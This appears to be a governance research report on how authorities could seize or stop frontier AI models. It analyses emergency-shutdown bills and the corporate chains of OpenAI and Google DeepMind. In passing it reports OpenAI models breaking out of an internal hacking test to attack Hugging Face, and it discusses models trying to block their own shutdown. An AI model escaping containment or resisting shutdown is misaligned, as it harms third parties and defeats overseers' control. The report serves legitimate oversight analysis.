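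A failed AI lab would become a nonprofit research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A failed cloud provider would become a public utility that sells computing power at regulated prices. Levies on advanced chips, large training runs and the designated companies would pay for the system.

Several of the proposed powers match items on the list. FDIC-Tech could forbid a failing company to delete its weights, even if a contract required the deletion. Designated companies would have to keep technical documentation, place their code in escrow and plan for their services to continue. The plan is weaker on retaining staff. It bans mass layoffs and allows competitive salaries, but it replaces stock options with deferred pay linked to public benefit, and researchers could still leave for a rival that offered shares.

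The larger gap is that New Consensus treats the failed firm as a single company. It gives OpenAI and Anthropic as hypothetical examples without explaining which legal entity the agency would enter. If LabCo in the invented group became insolvent while TopCo stayed solvent, the agency would own LabCo and its copy of the weights. TopCo would keep the rights in the code and data, and ResearchCo would continue training.

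The new institute would also depend on HostCo. The plan would use the Defense Production Act to allocate a failing company's computing power to FDIC-Tech, but LabCo's computers belong to HostCo. If HostCo failed too, the agency would convert it separately, and the group would have two points of entry. If HostCo stayed in business, the institute would be another of its customers.

The proposal would do little about a dangerous model at a profitable company, because only insolvency triggers it. Its valuation method would also be hard to defend in that case. It counts only intellectual property that has already earned revenue, so a powerful unreleased model would add nothing to the price.

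### Orders that leave ownership alone

An authority that only wants to stop a model may not need to take control of any company. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off access without giving officials any control over the company. They worked only because Anthropic obeyed, and an order of that kind could not have kept the models running under different management.

Two bills would give officials standing powers to issue such orders. Their reach depends heavily on which companies they cover.

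#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security act after a loss of control, a model's attempt to block its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The department could order a developer to stop running the model, cut off users or shut the system down. The developer would have to preserve the weights, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied. An appeal would not suspend the order.

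The order goes to a "covered entity", which must run the AI system or a product containing it, offer the system to third parties, and have had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, but the bill does not extend the order to the affiliates.

In the invented group, LabCo would be covered if it earned enough. ResearchCo would probably not be, because it trains models without offering them to anyone. If a separate sales company dealt with customers, the order might go to that company, which would have no weights to preserve. LabCo would then be covered only if an affiliate counted as a "third party", a term the bill does not define. A cloud company that ran the model and resold it on a large scale could itself be a covered entity.

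The bill might also not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke out. A lawyer could reply that the test was no longer in a controlled environment, which the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. Roll Call reports that one of the models had not been released, so it had earned no revenue from customers. The department could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

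#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would reach further, letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore stop training as well as customer access. It could also apply to particular groups of users, as the June controls applied to foreign nationals.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order binds that developer, each of its affiliates, and anyone who later acquires their business or assets. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and acts with them. HostCo would therefore break the law if it knowingly kept a forbidden training run going, even though no share transfer could bring HostCo under control. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and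 later models trained substantially on its outputs.

However, the definition of "affiliate" has a flaw. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", but TopCo owns LabCo directly. Read literally, the definition would leave out TopCo, the most obvious affiliate. The Kill Switch Act instead treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or both have the same controller. A court might well reject the literal reading, and TopCo would in any case be bound if it knowingly helped LabCo break the order. Adding the words "directly or" would remove the doubt.

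Developers could also try to avoid regulation by splitting into several companies, so that none crossed a spending or revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, because so few companies work at the frontier. They note that American law already provides several ways to disregard such divisions. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold shareholders responsible for a company's debts, or pool the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law sometimes treats linked companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control. These doctrines can extend a legal duty across a group, but they do not give an official control of the weights.

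They also criticise thresholds based on computing power, because developers have found ways to make smaller models very capable. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. But a dangerous model that stayed below the threshold would still be outside the emergency powers, unless it derived from a model already under an order.

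A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it repeatedly, with a new finding of risk each time. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years. Those penalties would matter less to ResearchCo's managers abroad if they and their assets stayed out of American reach.

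#### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, a Democratic member wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By the middle of that month, 11 AI bills had cleared committees but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

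The Kill Switch Act's sponsor, Ted Lieu, has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that he wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before newly elected members take their seats in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which may improve the bill's chances if it is reintroduced.

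#### Would an order rule out a takeover?

One clause in the FRONTIER Act is directly relevant to takeovers. It makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the President, can limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable unless another law authorised it and expressly referred to the clause.

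A takeover meant to stop a dangerous model would probably count as such an action. If a developer defied an order, the government could ask a court for an injunction, collect fines and prosecute the people responsible, but it could not replace the board for that reason. It could still take over a developer for a different reason, such as insolvency, if another statute allowed that. The clause could even block some shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act, which does not mention the clause.

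This protects developers from improvised seizures and gives them a clear procedure for challenging an order. It also assumes that the people who control the model will obey a court. If Congress wanted a takeover power for cases where they refuse, it would have to write one that named the clause and specified which companies in the group officials could enter.

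## Where would control of OpenAI's models have to pass?

OpenAI's group has three levels. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, is at the top and appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation in which investors hold shares. The companies below OpenAI Group employ people, serve customers and run the models. OpenAI and two state attorneys general have published a fair amount about the upper levels, but much less is public about the companies at the bottom, where an authority would probably find the model weights.

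### The companies in the group

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. To raise money, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and capped investors' returns. In a court filing against Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI (2025) described the subsidiary as subject to the nonprofit board's control.

A restructuring on 28 October 2025 removed the cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors now hold ordinary shares. Both have the same mission, "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

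When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Any shares OpenAI Group has sold since then will have changed these figures. The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's shares at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion.

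The newest public record of the lower companies is a campaign finance form, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which OpenAI OpCo, LLC filed in California in January in connection with a political committee. It lists OpenAI Global, LLC as the owner of 99 per cent of OpenAI OpCo, and Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the owners of OpenAI Global. OpenAI Group presumably controls OAI Corporation, but the form does not show this or who owns the remaining 1 per cent of OpenAI OpCo.

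Microsoft's place on the form is puzzling, because OpenAI says Microsoft is a shareholder of OpenAI Group, which is higher up the chain. Microsoft may hold interests at both levels, or OpenAI may not have finished reorganising the lower companies by January. An authority would need to know which is true, because the owners of a limited liability company can agree to give one of them a veto, and OpenAI Global's agreement is not public.

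| Company | What it does | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints OpenAI Group's directors, oversees safety, makes grants | Its safety and services contracts with OpenAI Group |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Issues shares to investors; its board oversees the business | How it owns the companies below it |
| OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global, LLC | Stand between OpenAI Group and OpenAI OpCo | Who appoints their managers, and any vetoes |
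| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Runs at least a large part of the business | Whether it owns the weights and employs all the researchers |

The evidence on which company employs the staff is indirect. The nonprofit's 2025 agreement with California refers to "employees of the PBC", but the lawyer who signed it for the nonprofit gave his title as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo. Customer contracts are split by region. OpenAI's terms of use name the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited as the contracting company for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and an American company for most others.

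Several US patents list OpenAI OpCo as their owner, but no register covers model weights. The California agreement mentions the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC as the case may be" (NFP means the nonprofit), so each may own some. The group also includes other companies. OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk case represented 21 OpenAI entities, 11 of them connected with an investment fund for start-ups.

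### The Foundation's powers

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the nonprofit with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities. OpenAI agreed under pressure from them to keep the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the conditions on which the attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead.

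The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's directors comes from Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. These shares carry the sole right to appoint directors and a right to remove them. The Foundation can therefore appoint every director, although it held only 26 per cent of the economic rights at closing. It keeps this power for as long as it holds the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

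Shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss directors but cannot choose their successors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by advocates critical of the restructuring, explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, reaching two-thirds without the Foundation would take about nine in ten of the remaining shares, which make up 74 per cent of the total. It would be impossible without Microsoft's 27 per cent.

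OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or amend its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares. With some exceptions for acquisitions, it needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, so an investor could not bypass the Foundation by persuading OpenAI Group to issue them.

#### Safety decisions

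OpenAI Group's directors must usually balance several interests, but on safety and security issues the charter requires them to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This would help an authority that wanted to stop a dangerous model, because a shareholder who lost money would find it hard to argue that the directors should have put profit first. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly extending to other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

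The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend its board meetings. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give it the right to approve actions relating to safety and security.

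The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance, but notes that outsiders still do not know which models were involved or why the committee acted.

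However, a power to halt releases may come too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal test, so there was no release to halt. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

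The approval right may also cover testing and training, but neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public. Even if the right is read broadly, the committee could only forbid activities or attach conditions to them. It could not make engineers keep a model running or hand over its weights.

The committee also has few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Taylor testified that OpenAI Group is the part that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI's main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. In September it still did not mention that there were two organisations or that the committee belonged to the nonprofit.

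#### Notice to the states

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

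The notice requirement does not give an attorney general a veto, so a court would have to decide if one objected. California's list also omits asset sales and licences, so OpenAI could perhaps give another organisation a copy of the weights without notice, provided control of OpenAI Group did not change.

### Are the two boards separate?

Much of the Foundation's control depends on whether its directors are willing to overrule OpenAI Group. At closing, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards "virtually identical" and described their members as largely deferring to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Both states required more separation between the boards within a year, by 28 October 2026.

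In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both its board and OpenAI Group's. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, to its board and safety committee. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

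Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off OpenAI Group's board. California instead requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. He counts if "current" means in office at the deadline. If it means in office at signing, one of the original directors should have left OpenAI Group's board, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced such a departure.

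The second reading seems to serve the condition's purpose better, since an outsider is likely to be at least as independent as an insider who gives up one of two seats. But when OpenAI described the structure, it promised that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which fits the first reading better. California has the stronger reason to ask for an explanation.

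On either reading, the two boards still mostly overlap. Unless someone has left without an announcement, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He also advises an AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department but recuses himself from OpenAI matters there, so his board seat does not give the government a way to instruct the Foundation.

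### Three possible points of entry

Suppose Congress passed a statute for AI developers modelled on the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, giving an official all the powers of a company's directors and shareholders. The table shows how such a statute would apply at each level of the group. The entries are inferences from the agreements and filings above, since no official has published a plan.

| Point of entry | What passes at once | What needs a further step | Who could contest it |
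| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Class N votes, vetoes, the safety committee and the Foundation's ordinary shares | A new OpenAI Group board, then new instructions to the companies below | The two attorneys general and the displaced directors |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Its board, its officers and its interests in companies below | Suspending the Foundation's rights | The Foundation, the attorneys general and other shareholders |
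| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Management of its staff, systems and contracts | Rights and contracts that other group companies hold | OpenAI Global and its owners |

#### Entering at the Foundation

The Foundation is a nonprofit without shares, so to control it an authority would have to replace its directors or take over their powers. The authority could then act as the safety committee and halt a release the same day, which would be enough for some authorities. It could also use the Class N shares to dismiss OpenAI Group's board and appoint another.

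A less obvious route is a contract for support and services. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models, research and intellectual property it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. An authority running the Foundation could therefore ask OpenAI Group for engineers before replacing any of that company's directors. It is uncertain how much the authority could obtain this way, because the contract is not public and any access must preserve the value of the intellectual property.

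The Foundation does not have the people the authority would need to keep a model running or move its weights. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive. The authority would have to appoint a new OpenAI Group board, which would then replace the managers of the companies below it and instruct the engineers. Lawyers could prepare the resolutions for these changes in advance and have them signed within hours, unless Microsoft or another owner had a veto at OpenAI Global.

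Charity law would also limit what the authority could do with its new position. The Foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public. Stopping a dangerous model fits that mission, but handing the weights to one country's armed forces might not. The authority's appointees could then face the same difficulty as the court-appointed officials at Nexperia, who had to act for the company rather than the minister. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and could take the appointees to court.

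Congress could override these state rules for a federal takeover, but it would have to specify whether the appointees served the mission or the government. The 21-day notice period might not delay the takeover. It applies when the Foundation consents to a change of control, and an official who used the Class N shares to choose new directors would leave those shares with the Foundation. The notice period could apply if the Foundation later gave up the shares.

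The attorneys general could also act without a new statute. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors kept OpenAI Group board members who were undermining the mission, or allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Such intervention would be slow. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, another nonprofit, in 2020, but a judge did not bar its former leader from paid office there until 2024.

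A private lawsuit could also change who controls OpenAI. In April 2026 Musk asked a court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their leadership positions and to undo the restructuring (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms*, 2026). In September Altman was still a director and the new structure remained in place.

#### Entering at OpenAI Group

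OpenAI Group is closer to the business, and an authority that took over its board could give orders to the chief executive at once. But if the Foundation kept its Class N rights, it could dismiss the authority's directors and appoint new ones. The boards overlap so much that most of the Foundation directors making that decision would be people the authority had just removed from OpenAI Group's board, and they could reappoint themselves.

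A government could not gain control by buying shares. If it had bought every share held by Microsoft, the employees and the other investors, it would have owned 74 per cent of OpenAI Group at closing but could not have appointed any directors. It could have used its votes to remove a third of the board each year, but the Foundation would have filled the vacancies. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the Trump administration stakes of 5 per cent, which would give the government even less influence.

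The authority could therefore rely on a statute that suspended the Class N rights, the Foundation's vetoes and the safety committee's approval right during the takeover, or it could enter the Foundation as well. The second option would make two points of entry, even if the same official took charge of both. If the authority entered the Foundation, it would gain little legally by also entering OpenAI Group, though it would save a step when time was short.

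The Foundation's directors would probably have a duty to fight a suspension, because it would take away the power that two states made OpenAI preserve. The attorneys general of those states would have good reason to support them. Both the Foundation and the other shareholders could also demand compensation. Ordinary shares have a price, but a right to appoint directors is hard to value when it pays no dividend and its holder can never sell it.

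The place where control would have to pass could change if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. If they lapsed, an authority or a private buyer could win control of OpenAI Group with a majority of ordinary votes.

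#### Entering at OpenAI OpCo

State officials already send their orders to OpenAI OpCo. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General sent its general counsel *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), a demand for documents about the Hugging Face attack. Alabama wanted to reach the whole group, so it defined "You" in the subpoena to include six named entities as well as their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates.

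The list shows how easily an official can misidentify the group's companies. It includes both OpenAI, Inc. and the OpenAI Foundation, which are the old and new names of the same nonprofit. It also includes "OpenAI, LP", which became OpenAI OpCo in January 2023, according to OpenAI's 2025 court filing. It omits OpenAI Group PBC, the company at the centre of the structure. The reference to parents and affiliates covers the omission, and that is probably enough for a subpoena, since the recipient only has to hand over documents that it has or controls. But a takeover order has to identify the companies whose directors it replaces.

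If the order correctly named OpenAI OpCo, the authority could start directing staff without waiting for the two boards above that company to change. This is the shortest route to an emergency shutdown, provided the engineers who run the model work for OpCo. The authority could also preserve logs and passwords before anyone had time to remove them.

But the other companies would keep their rights. OpenAI OpCo's managers answer to OpenAI Global, which could try to replace the authority's appointees unless the statute prevented it. If the Foundation or OpenAI Group owned the intellectual property, OpenAI OpCo might have only a licence, and the owner might be able to end it. The Irish company would keep its contracts with European users. Outsiders do not know which company signed each cloud contract or whether the supplier can withdraw after a takeover. Microsoft has its own access to OpenAI's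 models, and taking control of companies in the OpenAI group would not remove it.

On the reach test, the Foundation is the best single point of entry if the ownership chain below it works as OpenAI describes. Entry at any other point would leave the Foundation able to interfere unless a law stopped it. The main objection to entering at the Foundation is speed. A statute could address this by letting an official enter there and give binding orders to OpenAI Group and OpenAI OpCo from the first hour.

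### What happened in November 2023

None of this guarantees that people would obey. On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day. The board had the legal power to do this, and a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that it had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

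The board had more formal power than the Foundation has today, because the nonprofit then directly controlled how the business was managed, whereas now it appoints directors and oversees safety. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and supplied the computers, but it had no board seat and no vote on the dismissal.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed, and he still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

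OpenAI's board never lost a vote or a court case during those five days, and it still controlled the company that held the models. It gave way because it was about to lose almost everyone who could run or improve them. A walkout on that scale would defeat the purpose of a takeover meant to keep the models working. An authority that only wanted to stop a model would need far fewer people, but it would still have to consider where the departing staff went. In 2023, Microsoft had offered them jobs and had both the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so much of their work could have continued outside the board's control.

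One episode cannot show how staff would react to a government taking control. The directors gave little explanation for the dismissal, and employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that Altman's departure put at risk. An official with published evidence that a model was dangerous might win over more employees, and a government could restrict what a rival or supplier did with the technology. But some engineers might object more to working for the state than to losing a chief executive.

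The employees' shares also affect the choice of entry point. Taking over the Foundation would leave employees with their shares, although the price might fall. A statute that cancelled or seized OpenAI Group's ordinary shares would take property from the engineers the authority needed to keep, and would not give the authority any right to appoint directors.

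## Where would control of Google DeepMind's models have to pass?

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a business unit, so it has no directors for an authority to replace or shares to seize. Google created it in April 2023 by combining DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team within Google. The unit's staff, computers and contracts are spread among companies that all belong to Alphabet. Control taken at Alphabet should therefore reach them without having to pass through a nonprofit or an outside investor, as it might at OpenAI. But the same group of companies also runs Search, YouTube, Android and a large cloud business, which makes taking control at the top difficult.

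### From Alphabet to London

Alphabet Inc. is a publicly traded holding company. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), an exhibit to its latest annual report, lists only three subsidiaries, all registered in Delaware: Google LLC, XXVI Holdings Inc. and Alphabet Capital US LLC. Companies may omit subsidiaries that would not be significant even if combined, and Alphabet omits every DeepMind company. The exhibit does not show which company owns which, but Alphabet set up XXVI Holdings in 2017 to own its businesses, including Google.

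British filings cover the lower end of the chain. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 are the accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the original London company. It has a single share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny, which belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. The accounts name Google LLC as an intermediate parent and Alphabet as the ultimate one. The chain therefore appears to be:

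Alphabet Inc. → XXVI Holdings Inc. → Google LLC → DeepMind Holdings Limited → DeepMind Technologies Limited

There may be other companies between Google LLC and DeepMind Holdings. They would not dilute Alphabet's control if each was wholly owned, but an authority would have to identify them before it could replace the directors at each level.

The management chain for Gemini is shorter. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the title of chief executive. He reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. According to 9to5Google (2026), Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers.

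*Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its own leadership and research autonomy. Either way, the person in charge of Gemini now answers directly to Alphabet's chief executive, so an authority that controlled Alphabet's board could quickly get an order to that manager.

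When the London company approved its 2024 accounts, its two directors were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, who left day-to-day decisions to management. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was on the board. If an authority replaced Yi and Bohan, the researchers would probably keep taking instructions from the same people.

### What the UK company does

DeepMind Technologies does research under contract for the rest of the group. In 2024 other Alphabet companies paid it £1,325 million, which was its entire turnover. Its fees include a profit margin, and it made £174 million after tax.

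DeepMind says its "workforce is directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", which the accounts do not name. It reports that other group companies charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs, out of £1,114 million in administrative expenses.

Google UK Limited is the most likely employer of the London researchers. Google UK's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* describes a company with employees that provides marketing and research services to the group. Google UK had 7,029 staff in 2024, according to City AM, but no public filing shows how many of them work for Google DeepMind. An official who took over the company with DeepMind's name would probably find that a different company employs its researchers.

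The computers are elsewhere too. At the end of 2024 DeepMind Technologies owned equipment worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 0.8 megawatts, whereas a cluster for training frontier models needs tens or hundreds of megawatts. It also buys little from outside the group, paying suppliers about £15 million in the first half of 2026, according to its entry in the UK government's *Published reports* (2026). Google trains Gemini on chips it designs, in data centres that presumably belong to Google LLC or its other subsidiaries.

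Ownership of the model weights is harder to establish. The London company's accounts list only one intangible asset, £1.2 million of goodwill, but the company could still own models. It records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so a model it had developed would not appear on its balance sheet. The research contracts are better evidence. A customer that pays for all of a contractor's research usually owns the results, which suggests that Google LLC or another group company owns the weights. However, those contracts are not public, and DeepMind Technologies has held some of the group's intellectual property, as the named owner of US patents.

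Under Google's terms of service, most users, including those in Britain, contract with Google LLC, while users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with Google Ireland Limited.

Even the London company's money is mostly held by others. About two-thirds of its assets at the end of 2024 were debts that other group companies owed it, and most of the rest was tax refunds due to it. It takes part in a cash pool, in which one group company holds the cash of several others. An authority that entered only in London could have bills to pay while an affiliate held the cash, as Lehman's administrators there did in 2008.

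### Who holds Alphabet's votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares with the same economic rights but different voting rights. The table uses the January 2025 share counts from Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2025), and its percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Economic rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,833 million | 1 | 48% | 40% |
| B | 860 million | 10 | 7% | 60% |
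| C | 5,497 million | 0 | 45% | 0% |

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares. In recent years they have had slightly more than half of all the votes between them, though neither has had a majority alone. A government that bought every Class A and Class C share would have owned 93 per cent of Alphabet but lost any vote in which the two founders both opposed it.

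The law scholar Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes how a government might exploit this kind of structure. The US Constitution requires the US government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, but does not require it to take a whole company, so it could seize and pay for only the shares that carry control. Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks courts might be sceptical of such a novel approach. He writes mainly about Anthropic, but extends the argument to other AI companies that concentrate control in a few hands.

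The discount would be smaller at Alphabet because its Class B shares carry a full claim on profits. The government would owe about $70 billion for them per $1 trillion of Alphabet's value, before any premium for control.

Seizing the Class B shares might also eliminate their extra votes, because under Alphabet's charter a Class B share becomes a Class A share on almost any transfer. If the government took all the Class B shares and they converted, it would hold about 13 per cent of the votes instead of 60. Congress could pass a law that preserved the extra votes. It could also copy the Fannie Mae statute, which gave a regulator the shareholders' powers without transferring any shares.

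### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

A government seeking a narrower point of entry would have had a better one if DeepMind's founders had won more independence from Google. They negotiated for it for years, and the options they proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021.

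The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that such a structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, according to a press report quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. At the end of 2024, DeepMind's accounts still showed £1.1 billion in capital contributions from its parent and £559 million in accumulated losses.

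Singh reports that Google instead had DeepMind's work reviewed by an ethics board that it staffed mostly with Google executives. The board might have advised against a project, but it could not have given DeepMind control of its own models.

A new legal form would not have been enough either. To act alone, DeepMind would have needed to own its models, employ its researchers and have directors whom Google could not dismiss. It would also have needed computing power that Google could not cut off and income from outside Google. These requirements are close to the conditions that the FSB sets for a bank subsidiary that authorities plan to resolve separately. DeepMind Technologies' accounts do not establish that it meets any of them. Google LLC has to promise it financial support each year so that DeepMind's directors can treat the company as a going concern.

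The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain made a separation even harder. People from both labs built Gemini, so a company that contained only the old London lab would not have the whole team.

Some of Google's researchers have since gained independence by leaving. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other prominent researchers to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean said that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computers. An authority could take legal control of Discovery Loop without taking control of Google, but the company would still depend on Alphabet for computers, much as an independent DeepMind would have.

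### Three possible points of entry

The table applies the reach test to three levels of the chain, assuming a statute that lets an official take over a company's board. The entries are inferences from the filings.

| Point of entry | What the authority gains | What it also takes over | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet Inc. | Control of every company in the chain | Search, YouTube, Android, Google Cloud, self-driving cars and drug discovery | Staff or foreign governments may resist |
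| Google LLC | Probably the weights, the chips and most customer contracts | All of Google's businesses | Alphabet could replace the new managers unless the statute prevented it |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | Research contracts and debts owed by affiliates | Almost nothing else | The models would keep running elsewhere |

#### Alphabet

Entry at Alphabet would come closest to reaching everything the authority needed. It would also put the state in charge of Google Search and YouTube, which billions of people use, and this would raise a more serious free-speech problem than control of an AI model alone. Google Cloud rents computers to other AI developers, and Google owns part of Anthropic, so the authority would also gain influence over Gemini's competitors.

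Whoever took control would also have to keep the staff. In April 2026 Google let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Some London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May, and a member of the AI safety team resigned over the deal in June. An American official in charge of the whole company would probably face more opposition than this contract did.

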